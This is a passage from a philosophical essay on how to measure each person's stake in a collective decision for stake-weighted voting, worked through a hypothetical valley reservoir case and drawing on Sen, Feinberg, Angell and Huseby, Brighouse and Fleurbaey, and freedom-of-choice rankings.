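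This only works if people agree on the ranking. Some writers argued that they must, because anything that makes their preferences differ can go into the description of the positions, leaving nothing to disagree about. The philosopher John Broome replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. He sees no reason why different people should rank the positions alike. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Olga and Neil disagree about whether an academic's life is better than a banker's, and neither is obviously irrational or misinformed.

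Greaves and Lederman argue that a defender of extended preferences has no good way to deal with such disagreement. She could combine everyone's rankings into one, but the result may contradict how some people rank the lives they could lead themselves. She could accept only the comparisons that everyone agrees on, but in a country of several million people someone will dispute almost any comparison. Or she could say that fully rational people would agree. But if agreeing is part of what makes people rational, the account is circular, since one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and they are rational because they prefer the better life.

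Greaves and Lederman mention two alternatives. The first compares people by rank, so that Ben's tenth-best outcome is as good for him as Ana's tenth-best is for her. This is of little use for measuring stakes. If the list contains only the two options on the ballot, everyone has a stake of one place, and the valley returns to equal votes. If the list contains every possible life, Ben's stake depends on how finely someone divides the lives between farming and not farming. Ranking also seems unfair to people with modest wants. Someone content with cheap food would count as no worse off than someone satisfied only by caviar, provided each has what he likes best. The second alternative treats the strength of a desire as a basic fact that people can compare, as parents do when they say that one child wants an extra scoop more than another. Greaves and Lederman think this might work, though hardly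 anyone has explored it.

A group could also compare people's circumstances instead of their mental states. John Rawls judged how well off people are by their command of resources that are useful whatever their aims. The economist Amartya Sen instead compares what people can do and be, because one person may need more resources than another to live equally well. Both approaches make comparison easier, but they move away from welfare as hedonists and desire theorists understand it.

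Comparisons of welfare between people can be partial. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, pointed out that earlier writers had mostly assumed that welfare was either fully comparable or not comparable at all. His Nobel lecture, Sen (1999), illustrates a position between these two with the burning of Rome. We can be sure that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't match his welfare to theirs unit for unit. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models the same idea mathematically with an ordering that ranks some pairs of people's conditions but not others.

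The valley could do this by giving each stake a range. Suppose the figures for Ana, Ben and Carla might each be too high or too low by a factor of two, independently of the others.

| Person | Best estimate, in years | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 3 | 1.5 to 6 |
| Carla | 1 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

Ben and Carla each have more at stake than Ana wherever the true figures lie, but either might have more at stake than the other. A stake-weighted vote among the three is also too close to call, because Ben and Ana, who oppose the reservoir, might have as little as 1.6 years between them, while Carla might have as much as 2. If the errors were no larger than a factor of 1.5, Ben and Ana would have at least 2.1 years against Carla's 1.5 at most, and the reservoir would fail. The result of the housing vote in Cambridge is more robust, since it would stay the same even if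 the renters' stakes were off by a factor of eleven. Equal votes do the most damage when stakes are very unequal, and in those cases a rough scale is enough to identify the people with the most to lose.

### People who expect little

Ranges of this kind allow for random errors, but some errors follow a pattern. Sen describes how destitute people, exploited labourers and housewives in societies that subordinate women may come to terms with their situation, taking what pleasure they can in small achievements and wanting only what they can realistically get. Philosophers call the result adaptive preferences. Their deprivation is as severe as ever, but a measure based on pleasure or desire may hardly register it.

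This problem can carry over to a measure of stakes, both for people who would lose from a decision and for people who would gain. If Ben grew up expecting landlords to evict him, he might report that eviction would lower his satisfaction by only half a point, the same drop Ana reports for losing a holiday home. A woman who has carried water from a well all her life may say that a tap would make little difference to her. Both would receive less weight in the vote because they have had so little. Someone with expensive tastes would receive more, because small disappointments greatly lower her satisfaction.

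Willingness to accept, equivalent income and life satisfaction all depend on what people say they want or how they judge their lives, so adaptation distorts all of them. Health measures are less vulnerable to this if the weights come from a broad sample of the population rather than from the people affected. An objective list avoids the problem because it can include secure water whether or not the woman has learned to want it.

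But adaptation is not always an error. If Ben is cheerful again a year after the move, a hedonist has to say that his loss was smaller than it looked, and Ben may well agree. In Sen's examples, by contrast, people have adjusted to hardship that they could and should have been spared. A valley that adjusts the figures needs to distinguish these cases, and an official should have a good reason for overruling what Ben says about his own life. Even with perfect weights, people who have adapted may vote for the arrangement that keeps them down. Brighouse and Fleurbaey raise the case of women who support decisions that confirm their own subordination, but leave open how a democracy should respond.

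### Extra weight for the worse off

Once each person in the valley has a welfare figure, the residents still have to decide whether to apply prioritarian weighting, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey do with their function f. If f is the square root, a fall in welfare from 16 to 9 counts as 1 (4 − 3), and so does a fall from 100 to 81 (10 − 9). A loss of 7 units for the worse-off person therefore counts as much as a loss of 19 for the better-off person.

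Using the square root requires more comparison than using a plain difference in welfare, because people in the valley have to know where zero is as well as how well off they are relative to one another. Adding 100 units to everyone's level leaves the size of every loss unchanged. But under the square root, the fall from 116 to 109 now counts 0.33 and the fall from 200 to 181 counts 0.69, so the better-off person has about twice the stake of the other.

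Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept the extra demands because they think stakes should be based on a theory of justice. Otherwise, they argue, giving people power in proportion to their stakes would sometimes work against justice. They admit that giving the poor more power may sound odd, but note that voting systems once excluded people without property, partly on the ground that only taxpayers had a stake in political decisions. They don't claim that weighting votes toward the poor would be a good remedy for today's inequalities.

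Angell and Huseby object that the extra weight may not bring about more justice. They imagine a disadvantaged voter who holds a mistaken view of justice and helps to elect a president who shares it. Her policies make him worse off, so his next vote weighs more, which helps to re-elect her. The formula does give him more weight as he becomes worse off. With the square root, a loss of four units counts 0.54 for someone at 16 and 0.76 for someone who has fallen to 9. But the case is invented, and they do not estimate how often disadvantaged people vote against their own interests. Equal votes would allow the same mistakes but would not magnify them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey rely on good public deliberation to correct false beliefs about what policies do, but it is less clear what would correct a false belief about justice.

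Angell and Huseby's other main objection is that prioritarian weights favour one view of what justice requires before anyone has voted. People disagree about justice, and a democracy is supposed to settle such disagreements by voting. Even citizens who agree with the favoured view have had no part in choosing it. The objection would not apply if everyone already agreed about justice, but there would then be much less to vote on.

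This is a serious objection to any official who picks f on her own. It is less specific to prioritarian weights than it first appears, because leaving f out is also a choice. Without f, the valley treats a year of healthy life as equally important whoever loses it, a utilitarian view that many people reject. Angell and Huseby also make such choices. They would exclude interests in harming others, and they think that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, although they insist that this is not a principle of distributive justice. The valley could let its residents choose f in an earlier vote with equal weights. That would answer the complaint that nobody asked them, but those equal weights would also need a defence.

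Angell and Huseby also claim that Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure the wrong thing. They read Brighouse and Fleurbaey as defining a person's stake as the gap between how well off she is and how well off justice entitles her to be. Two people with the same gap would then have equal stakes in a decision, even if it affected one hugely and the other barely.

This doesn't follow from the formula. Suppose two people both start at 100, and f is again the square root. If one falls to 64, her stake is 10 − 8 = 2. If the other falls to 99, his stake is about 0.05, so hers is about 40 times as large. Angell and Huseby also compare a man who is slightly worse off than he should be and barely affected by the decision with a woman who has what she is due but whose life plans depend on the outcome. They claim that his stake would be larger. But if he falls from 90 to 89, his stake is again only about 0.05,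 while hers is 2 if she falls from 100 to 64. The sentence they quote from Brighouse and Fleurbaey defines stakes by the *impact* of decisions on people's advantage, which is what the formula measures.

A narrower version of the charge is correct. If f bends sharply enough, a small loss to someone very badly off can outweigh a large loss to someone comfortable. With f(I) = −1/I, a fall from 10 to 9 counts about 0.011 and a fall from 100 to 64 about 0.006. A prioritarian may welcome that result as just, but it would be strange to say the decision *affects* the first person more. It is clearer to measure the stake as the change in welfare and to treat the choice of f as a separate decision about how much weight that stake should have. Residents could then argue about how much priority the poor deserve without also arguing about how much Ben would lose.

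### Dev's zero

No choice of f gives Dev a vote, because his welfare is the same either way, so his stake is still zero.

A welfarist can reply that the zero is only as reliable as the estimate of Dev's compensation. An objective list of what is good for a person can include autonomy, since living by one's own informed choices may be good for a person in itself. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count both conducting one's own life and being recognised as able to do so among people's basic interests. If forced removal is bad for Dev in this way, a cheque that covers the price of his house and restores his spirits still leaves him worse off. Full compensation would require a larger cheque, and perhaps no cheque would be large enough.

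Officials also can't be sure that the compensation is right. Suppose they think Dev is equally likely to end up better or worse off by two years of healthy life. His expected change in welfare is zero, but the expected size of his stake is two years, twice Carla's. He is the person best placed to say whether he would end up better or worse off. He also has a large stake in whether the reservoir comes with compensation, so he should have a say in the terms.

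This reply covers most real cases of removal with compensation, where nobody can honestly claim that the compensation exactly equals the loss. It doesn't cover the case where Dev agrees that the offer makes up for everything, including his lost autonomy, but still thinks his neighbours have no business deciding whether he moves. A welfarist could add that being consulted is also good for Dev. But he would lose that good because he was left out of the vote, not because the reservoir was built, so his stake in the reservoir would still be zero.

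## What does an interest-based measure count?

Dev's welfare figure is zero because it combines everything that happens to him into one total. An interest-based measure starts from the separate items, such as his tie to the land, his housing and his financial security.

### Interests and wants

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed an account of interests in *Harm to Others* (1984), a book about what the criminal law may forbid. His earlier essay *Harm and Self-Interest* defines having an interest in something as standing to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Feinberg admits that the definition is circular, because nobody can apply it without already knowing what counts as a gain or a loss. His distinction between two kinds of interest is more informative.

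A person's welfare interests are in things she needs whatever her aims, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests are stable, long-range goals that she values at least partly for their own sake, such as raising a family or writing a book. Carla has a welfare interest in secure water, and Ben has a welfare interest in his income and an ulterior interest in farming.

Health is good for people even if they don't want it. Ulterior interests do depend on wants, so Ben would lose his interest in farming if he stopped caring about it. But a strong want is not enough to create an ulterior interest. Feinberg argues that few football fans have one in their team's victory, however badly they want it, unless they have bet on it. The want must be deep-rooted and stable, and the person must have a reasonable hope that it will be fulfilled and be able to influence whether it is through her own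 efforts. A tourist who once photographed the valley might be sorry to see it flooded, but the flooding would not harm her interests.

The condition about influence suits a theory of harm better than a theory of voting. People without a vote may be unable to influence a decision, but it would be wrong to conclude that they have no interest in it. In the valley's case, the test should be whether Ben could pursue his goal if the decision went his way.

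Setbacks to interests also differ from suffering. Henberg explains in *Taming the Beast*, a 1985 review of Feinberg's book, that someone can damage a person's reputation without her ever finding out. Feinberg counts this as harm because he treats harm as an objective setback to an interest. Ben's stake in the farm therefore doesn't shrink if he turns out to be cheerful.

### A score for each resident

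Angell and Huseby give no formula for combining their three variables: how many of a person's interests a decision affects, how important they are to her, and how far it affects them. A simple one is

stake = sum, over all affected interests, of (importance × size of the change).

The sum has one term for each interest. Suppose importance runs from 0 to 10, and change runs from −1 (the reservoir completely defeats the interest) to +1 (it fully secures the interest).

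| Person | Importance × change | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Family holidays: 2 × −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ben | Farming: 8 × −1; financial security: 8 × −0.5 | 12 | 0 |
| Carla | Secure water: 8 × +0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Dev | Living on ancestral land: 9 × −1; housing: 6 × +0.5; financial security: 8 × +0.75 | 9 | 9 |
| Elif | Everything that depends on her staying alive: 160 × −1, with probability 1% | 1.6 | 0 |

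Elif's entry follows Feinberg, who calls staying alive a supreme welfare interest. In his view, it has no value apart from the interests it serves, but hardly any of them can advance without it. The table assumes that Elif has 20 interests that depend on her staying alive, with an average importance of 8. Scoring her life as a single interest worth at most 10 would make her death count as barely worse than Ben's loss of farming.

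These weights are invented. They make the totals for Ana, Ben, Carla and Elif exactly four times their welfare figures in years, where Elif's figure is her 40 years multiplied by her 1% risk. Only Dev's total can break this pattern, and whether it does depends on how the valley treats his gains.

| Person | Losses plus gains | Losses only | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
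| Ben | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Carla | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Dev | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Elif | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If only losses count, Carla has no say in whether she gets secure water. Bengtson (2021), in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, rejects the view that only people whom a decision affects negatively can claim a say. He argues that whether gains count depends on the reasons for the all-affected principle. If people should have a say because it leads to better outcomes, gains have to count, since Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem uses how much the options differ for each person. If the principle existed only to protect people from one another, it might give losses priority.

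Even then, the valley's residents would need to know what counts as a loss. Henberg reports Feinberg's view that giving $100 to someone who is doing well benefits her, while rescuing someone from death only restores him to a normal condition, so failing to rescue him harms him. If Carla's present water supply is dangerous, rejecting the reservoir is more like failing to rescue her than like withholding a gift.

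Adding gains to losses has the stranger result that Dev's stake would rise from 18 to 20 if the council offered him enough money to improve his financial security by 1 instead of 0.75. Weighting votes this way can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose Dev's gains come to 9.1, so that he ends up slightly better off and votes for the reservoir. He and Carla then have a combined weight of 22.1 against 14.4 for Ben, Ana and Elif, so the reservoir passes even though its opponents lose over 10 units more than its supporters gain.

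The valley should therefore use the difference to set the weight of votes, which gives Dev a weight of zero again. But it has reason to use the sum to decide who gets a vote at all, because a decision that takes away one large part of someone's life and offers him another in exchange plainly affects him.

### How many interests does Ben have?

If a measure adds up interests, a person can raise their total by dividing one interest into several. Ben could list farming as four interests, namely working outdoors, being his own boss, using his skills and keeping his tenancy, and claim an importance of 8 for each. His measured loss from farming would rise from 8 to 32 without any change in his life.

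To prevent this, the importance of an interest's parts has to add up to the importance of the whole interest. The valley could ensure this by giving each resident 100 points to divide among all her interests. Splitting an interest would then gain her nothing, and the number of interests would no longer matter in itself. But a fixed budget, like Goodin and Tanasoca's equal budget of voting power, treats everyone as having the same amount to lose overall, so Elif's death would count as a loss of 100 points whether she had 40 years left to live or four.

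Interests also depend on one another. Henberg praises Feinberg for treating them as a network. Losing financial security, for example, sets back most of a person's other goals, though it might advance her goal of becoming more persevering. Feinberg judges the size of a harm by its effect on the whole network. Adding up separate losses can therefore overstate or understate the harm. If Ben's income matters partly because it pays for his daughter's schooling, adding both in full counts the schooling twice. But losing both his farm and his savings may be worse than the sum of the two separate losses, because he could have used the savings to pay for another lease.

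Double counting can also arise when one person loves another. Feinberg counts a lasting concern for someone else's well-being among a person's own interests if the person cares about it at least partly for its own sake. An injury to a child therefore also harms a loving parent. Passing sympathy for a stranger doesn't count as an interest. The political theorist Brian Barry, whose view Feinberg criticises, leaves concern for others out of a person's interests.

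A measure based on Feinberg's view would count Ben's loss again for every relative who loves him, and would give less weight to the same loss if the tenant had no family. On Barry's view, a mother whose child lives below the dam would have no stake of her own in the child's safety. Feinberg's view seems better for deciding who gets a vote, since losing a child would upend the mother's life too. But using it to weight votes would give large families an advantage that is hard to justify.

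### Who decides what is important?

Angell and Huseby let importance depend on how much an interest matters to the person. Their measure can therefore distinguish Ben from a neighbour who farms only because his father did. But it also gives people a reason to exaggerate, and those who have learned to expect little may rate their own needs too low. A public list avoids both problems but would give Ben and his neighbour the same score for farming.

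Feinberg's distinction suggests measuring the two kinds of interest differently. A public list could set the importance of welfare interests, because people need water and health whatever they say about them. Residents could then rate their own ulterior interests within a fixed total, so that Ana could give her holiday home a 10 only by taking points from something else. This would limit exaggeration but not prevent it, because Ana could put most of her points on the house if she knew that the reservoir was the only vote that year.

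A public list could also go beyond needs. Suppose the council believes that moving to town would make Ben more open-minded, and enters this as a gain. Feinberg objects to this kind of reasoning, arguing that being a good person differs from being well off, so a better character is directly in someone's interest only if he wants one. It may still be good for Ben to become open-minded, but the council couldn't set that against the loss of his farm.

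### Which interests should the valley leave out?

Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle excludes offensive interests, such as interests in harming others. They don't argue for this or say how to identify such interests. Feinberg's conditions for an interest don't rule them out, because a neighbour who has worked for 20 years to drive Dev's community out of the valley has a stable, long-range goal that his own efforts can influence. Excluding him requires a separate moral rule.

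The rule also has to be applied before anything is weighed. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out that John Stuart Mill used this order for harm. He first asked whether someone's conduct damaged other people's interests, and only then whether interfering with it would promote the general welfare. If the valley instead weighed the neighbour's hostility against Dev's interests, enough hostile neighbours could outweigh those interests.

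In discussing how to limit the idea of harm, McLeod distinguishes people's needs from their attitudes. This distinction would exclude the neighbour's hostility and any resident's distaste for concrete. Applied strictly to votes, it might also exclude Dev's attachment to his ancestors' land, which is not obviously a need. Feinberg's own restriction is also unsuitable. He would have the criminal law forbid only setbacks that wrong someone by violating her rights, but a tenant whose lease has run out still has a great deal to lose, even though he may have no right to stay.

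A safer, narrower rule is to exclude an interest only if its aim is for someone else to lose. The owner of a hotel in the valley may count her interest in earning a living, but not a wish to see her competitor ruined. Some cases will still be hard to decide, but a broad power to exclude interests would let officials reduce the stake of anyone whose goals they disliked.

### All interests, or only essential ones?

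A decision about a reservoir affects thousands of people in some way, including those who drive past it. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, limits the all-affected principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Self-development means acquiring the capabilities a person needs to realise her potential, and self-determination means being able to govern her own life and take part in governing what she shares with others. Food, shelter, education and security matter a great deal for these interests, but finding a new film sold out does not. Among people whose essential interests are affected, those affected more have a stronger claim to inclusion.

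Ana's holiday home would probably no longer count. Ben's and Dev's scores depend on how narrowly the valley reads the list. On a narrow reading, Ben's livelihood is essential but his love of farming isn't, so his stake falls from 12 to 4, the same as Carla's. The result for Dev is worse, because his tie to the land disappears while his better house and extra money remain, and he now looks like the person who gains most from the reservoir. Warren's definitions are broad enough to avoid this, since being able to stay in one's home is part of governing one's own life. But on a broad reading, nearly any serious goal could count as self-development, and the list would then exclude little beyond trivial effects.

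The valley could use a threshold instead of a list. Everyone with at least 1 unit at stake, adding losses and gains, would get one equal vote. Officials would no longer have to work out whether Ben has three or four times as much at stake as Carla. They would only have to examine people near the threshold, such as Ana at 0.8 and Elif at 1.6. But Elif's vote would count as much as Ben's, although his stake is more than seven times hers.

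A threshold also excludes small losses, even when their total is large. If a thousand people owned holiday homes in the valley and each lost 0.8 units, they would lose 800 units in total, but none would have a vote. Warren's proportional claims would restore the difference between Ben and Elif, but wouldn't help people whose losses fall below the threshold.

The size of a stake doesn't explain every exclusion either. Robert Nozick imagined several people who want to marry a woman who loves someone else. Her choice affects them, but that doesn't entitle them to a vote on it. Warren replies that their preferences cannot override her essential interest in making the choice. That conclusion is right, but one of the suitors might be miserable for years, so his stake need not be small. He has no vote because it would give him power over a choice that belongs to her. Essential interests can therefore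 limit what a group may decide, as well as determine who has a say. Dev might claim similar protection for his home, though the households in a valley can't each decide separately whether to have a reservoir.

Warren finds the argument for proportional power compelling but thinks unequal votes could never be legitimate, because people regard an equal vote as public recognition of their equal moral worth. He would keep votes equal and let people express their stakes through their other rights. Someone with a lot to lose can organise, protest or sue, while others can choose not to. Officials then don't have to measure anyone's stake, but as Warren acknowledges, people with money, status and education find it easier to use these rights.

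### Do the rich have more at stake?

The sum seems to favour rich people too, because they have more interests that a decision can affect. Suppose Ana has ten investments in the valley, each with an importance of 4, and the reservoir would halve what each is worth to her. The investments add 20 units to her stake, making it much larger than Ben's 12.

Angell and Huseby agree that it would be implausible for investments and property to give the rich more voting power than the poor. Their first reply is that other people, sometimes many of them, will have competing interests, for example in protecting wildlife, open land or affordable housing. That may stop Ana from winning, but it doesn't answer the complaint that she has more say than Ben. The reply also fails whenever her opponents are few or some of these interests favour her side.

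Angell and Huseby also reply that people with little autonomy will often have stronger interests, because autonomy matters more to them. If this doubled Ben's score, he would have 24 units against Ana's 20.8. But the result depends on the size of the extra weight, and they leave open which principle should set it. The extra weight also goes to people who lack autonomy, who are not always the people who lack money. A pensioner with a small income, good health and plenty of free time might get none.

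Feinberg's account gives a better result in the example. Ana's investments are means to an interest in financial security. She would still be rich if she lost all ten, so the reservoir hardly affects that interest. Counting each investment as a separate interest is the same mistake as splitting Ben's farming into four.

This answer does not cover everything money can buy, because money also lets people take up more goals that they value for their own sake. Ana, for example, might be devoted to a vineyard, a racing stable and a private museum. Angell and Huseby accept that some rich people would have more influence for this reason. They add that an extra say on one decision takes nothing away from people whom that decision doesn't affect. That is a fair reply to complaints about Ana's votes in other valleys. In her own valley, however, each person's weight is a share of the total, so every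 unit added to Ana's stake reduces Ben's share.

### Is this welfare under another name?

Feinberg holds that human well-being consists in advancing interests of these kinds, and that what is in a person's interest overall is to advance them all harmoniously. If the valley counts every interest, weights each by its contribution to a person's life, and subtracts losses from gains, the result is the change in her welfare on many desire and objective-list theories. The column of differences in the second table is such a measure, and it also gives Dev a zero.

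Two of the basic interests that Brighouse and Fleurbaey identify might keep the measures distinct. These are an agency interest in conducting one's own life and a recognitional interest in being recognised as able to do so.

If Dev's agency interest has an importance of 10 and his neighbours set it back by 0.4 when they decide where he will live, his score is −4 instead of zero. But a welfarist can count the same loss and require more compensation. The interest-based measure differs from the welfarist one only if money cannot cancel this loss. That would be a claim about the kind of loss, which no choice of weights can express.

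Dev's recognitional interest adds nothing to his stake in the reservoir, because the insult comes from being left out of the vote. Counting such interests would also be circular. If officials gave Ana a low weight and this offended her, the offence would increase her stake, so they would have to raise her weight.

Recognition is a better argument for a minimum say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey oppose ranking ordinary adults by moral competence partly because an officially low status would damage the recognitional interests of those ranked low. Warren fears that people might feel a low stake as a judgement on their character, even though it isn't one. The valley could respond by giving every adult resident one vote and extra weight only to those with large stakes.

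An interest-based measure therefore differs from a welfare-based one only if the valley's residents leave some interests out or don't let gains cancel losses. If they never let gains cancel losses, they get the bad vote described earlier, in which a nearly indifferent man decided the outcome in favour of the reservoir. The restriction is most plausible for Dev's agency interest, because extra money doesn't give him back the decision about where to live. If that decision is what matters, his neighbours would do better to measure his control over his life directly than to include it in a total and then not let gains offset its loss.

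## What does an autonomy-based measure count?

Autonomy can be the reason for giving affected people a say, and it can also be a measure of how much a decision affects them. Neither claim implies the other, though writers often conflate them. Someone who values autonomy might measure stakes by interests because interests are easier to observe, and a utilitarian might measure changes in autonomy because people are usually happier when they run their own lives.

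Angell and Huseby base the all-affected principle on autonomy but measure people's interests. They think people should be authors of their own lives and co-authors of decisions that they can only make together. In their case of three voters and three decisions, each voter has most at stake in a different decision. They conclude that weighting the votes leaves people with more autonomy than equal votes do, but autonomy isn't one of the variables they use to calculate the weights.

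Suppose the first decision is whether to silence a noisy road outside one voter's house. The noise makes her miserable, but she has the same plans, options and independence with or without it. Her stake is large if the group measures interests. If it measures autonomy, her stake is close to zero and she would probably lose the vote.

Angell and Huseby could reply that getting one's way on what matters most is itself a kind of control over one's life. They claim that proportional weights always improve people's chances of getting their way on the decisions that affect them most. This isn't true in small groups. If Ben, Carla and Ana have equal votes, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose the reservoir, each has a 75% chance of getting their way. With stake-weighted votes, Ben always decides, so the other two get their way only half the time. If no other decision affects Carla as much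 as the reservoir, weighting has reduced her control over what matters most to her.

Angell and Huseby come closer to measuring autonomy itself in their criticism of Brighouse and Fleurbaey. They say that a decision affects one person more than another partly because it makes more difference to how much she can control and choose her own life. The valley could try to measure that difference directly, through her plans, her options, or her subjection to other people.

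### Life plans

Angell (2019) argues in *A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights* that a person should have a vote on a decision if and only if it will actually affect her autonomously chosen, central life plans, or prevent her from developing or revising such plans. The principle uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, which requires that a person have the mental abilities to choose for herself, an adequate range of options, and freedom to pursue what she has chosen without interference.

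A person's plan is central if it organises many of her other choices and is fundamental to her sense that her life is her own. It doesn't have to last long, and its content doesn't matter. If Norway closed its borders, most tourists could go elsewhere without changing how they live, so they would have no claim to a vote. But a German who kept returning to the Lofoten islands for longer and longer stays might eventually have one.

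Angell takes no position on weighting, so the principle only determines who gets a vote. To derive weights from it, the valley's residents could multiply the share of a person's choices that a plan organises by how far the reservoir blocks that plan. If farming organises 80% of Ben's choices and the reservoir ends it, he scores 0.8. If Dev's whole way of life depends on his ancestors' land, he might score 0.9. Ana's holidays might organise 5% of her choices, and she could spend them elsewhere, so she scores at most 0.05.

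Dev does have a large stake on an autonomy-based measure, because the decision blocks his plan, even if something else makes up for the loss. Money may help him form new plans, but it doesn't make the old one possible.

Elif's 1% chance of losing all her plans gives her a score of 0.01 on this measure, so Ben's stake is 80 times hers. In expected years of healthy life, it was only 7.5 times hers. The gap widens because a share can't exceed 1, so losing 40 years of life counts as only slightly worse than losing a farm. Angell's own principle counts only actual effects, so Elif has no claim unless the dam is going to fail or her fear of it changes how she lives.

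People can also suffer without any change to their plans, as the woman by the noisy road does. Angell accepts that nobody has a claim to vote on a decision that leaves everyone's autonomy untouched, but expects few such decisions. For example, if Britain switched to driving on the right, devoted owners of vintage cars could no longer drive them. The government would have to take the money for new road layouts from hospitals or schools, and some people would see the change as a matter of national identity. Counting such effects makes the principle less restrictive than it first appears, since the cost of almost any policy affects somebody's plans. This would matter less with weighted votes, because remote effects would carry little weight.

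Angell also wants to exclude small children because they don't yet have autonomously chosen plans. A four-year-old who wants to drive therefore gets no vote on driving licences. But the principle covers decisions that prevent people from acquiring the mental abilities they need for autonomy. Lead in the valley's drinking water could do that to a four-year-old, so Angell's reasoning seems to give her a claim to a vote on the water supply, which a trustee could cast for her.

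### Options

Second, the valley could measure a person's options. Raz thinks autonomy requires an adequate range of them, not as many as possible. As Angell explains, losing access to education reduces a person's autonomy, but losing one brand of ice cream doesn't. Another option can replace one that disappears before someone has committed herself to it, but if she has already built her life around it, its loss prevents her from having the life she chose. On this view, if enough decent alternatives remain, Ben and Dev may have nothing at stake in their range of options, and their loss is the interference with plans they have already made.

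Economists have tried to measure freedom of choice more finely by ranking menus, or sets of available options. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) prove that three simple axioms determine the whole ranking.

1. *No choice is no choice.* All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the option is.
2. *More is better than one.* A menu with two different options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
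3. *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

The only consistent ranking that satisfies all three axioms ranks menus by their number of options. For example, Ben's possible jobs might be farming, warehouse work, clock repair and road mending. By the first axiom, a menu with only farming offers as much freedom as one with only the warehouse. If clock repair is added to both, the third axiom makes {farming, clocks} equal to {warehouse, clocks}. The first axiom also makes {clocks} equal to {roads}, so if the warehouse is added to both, {warehouse, clocks} equals {warehouse, roads}. Therefore {farming, clocks} equals {warehouse, roads}, although the two menus have no job in common. The same steps work for menus of any size, and the second and third axioms ensure that a longer menu always ranks above a shorter one.

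Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle", and Ben's case shows why. Suppose he can farm, repair clocks or work in the warehouse. The reservoir then ends farming, but a road-mending job becomes available and a second, identical warehouse opens. Ben is now freer by counting, because he has four options instead of three.

The obvious remedy is to give more important options more weight. Klemisch-Ahlert's *Freedom of choice* (1993) rejects the first axiom, because being forced into a life with enough food and basic liberties is not the same as being forced into starvation without them. If we give each option a positive weight and rank menus by total weight, the other two axioms still hold. With a weight of 8 for farming and 2 for every other job, Ben's total falls from 12 to 8, so he is less free.

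But the axioms no longer determine the ranking. Klemisch-Ahlert shows that all possible weights agree on how two menus compare only when one menu contains everything in the other. Ben's new menu lacks farming and his old one lacks road-mending, so the ranking of the two depends on the weights.

The weights could come from Ben's own preferences. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, distinguishes rankings that use no preferences, a single preference or several. If a ranking uses only a single preference, a menu is worth only as much as its best option, and the measure of freedom becomes a measure of welfare. Adaptation is a problem here too. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, imagines a man who wants to be a doctor until the government bans medical schools, and then comes to prefer farming. Some rankings imply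 that he is now as free as before. With the weights above, if Ben gave up on farming and rated it at 2 like everything else, the total for his old menu would fall to 6, and the reservoir would appear to have made him freer.

Some writers therefore use the preferences that a reasonable person could hold, but they disagree about what is reasonable. Costella would instead use a person's actual preferences to judge whether an option helps her express what she cares about by choosing. An option she would turn down can still count, because turning it down also expresses what she cares about.

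Another approach measures how different the options are. Pattanaik and Xu see ignoring these differences as the main weakness of their third axiom. A second warehouse job adds hardly anything to a menu that already has one, but it might add a great deal to a menu with only farming. Klemisch-Ahlert treats options as points in a space of characteristics, and a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the area that the existing ones span.

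Suppose we score jobs from 0 to 10 for time outdoors and for independence. Farming is at (10, 10), warehouse work at (0, 0) and clock repair at (0, 10), so Ben's old menu forms a triangle. The second warehouse adds nothing, as it should. But replacing farming with road-mending, at (10, 0), turns the triangle into its mirror image. Under Klemisch-Ahlert's axioms, mirror-image menus offer equal freedom, so Ben has exactly as much freedom as before.

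The change makes Ben freer if we count his options, less free if we weight them, and leaves him as free as before if we measure their range. Only the weighted measure reflects the loss of the job that matters most to him, and it does so because we supplied the weights.

### Subjection to another's power

A person's plans and options can stay the same while someone else has the power to take them away. Suppose Ben's landlord can end the lease whenever he likes, but is kind and never would. Ben keeps his farm and all his options, but only because of the landlord's goodwill. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination, and they object to the power even if nobody ever uses it.

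A measure of options can partly account for this. *Measuring freedom, and its value* proposes one that depends on how robustly a person's options are available, so a farm that Ben could lose at any moment would presumably count for less than one he holds securely.

The valley could also measure subjection directly. A rough measure is the most that someone else could make a person lose at will, or what she would lose by escaping that power, whichever is less. Escape matters because a threat has less force if she can easily leave. People often overestimate how easy leaving is, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out. They think it naive to justify authoritarian management by saying that workers can quit, since workers usually lose a lot by quitting.

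If the landlord could take three years of healthy life from Ben by evicting him, and Ben could escape only by giving up the farm himself, his subjection is 3. After the reservoir is built, he works in a warehouse. His new boss can dismiss him, but similar jobs are easy to find, so his subjection is perhaps 0.2. The reservoir has reduced his subjection by 2.8, but it did so by destroying the farm before the landlord could take it. Subjection can fall because a person has lost what others could have taken from her, so a fall is not always good for her.

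Elif's case is more favourable to the measure. The people who run the dam could kill her by neglecting it, and if nobody checks their work, she depends on their care every day, even on days when the dam holds. If moving out of the flood zone would be as bad for her as losing two years of healthy life, her subjection rises from 0 to 2. It would be lower if she could force an independent inspection.

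Whether Elif's position counts as subjection depends on what makes power over people objectionable. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, mentions three things that might make a government's power objectionable: it imposes legal obligations, it enforces them by threats, or its decisions affect people's ability to live as they see fit. An eviction order subjects Dev to all three. The dam doesn't order Elif to do anything, so she is subject to power only in the third sense.

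### Dev, Ben and Elif compared

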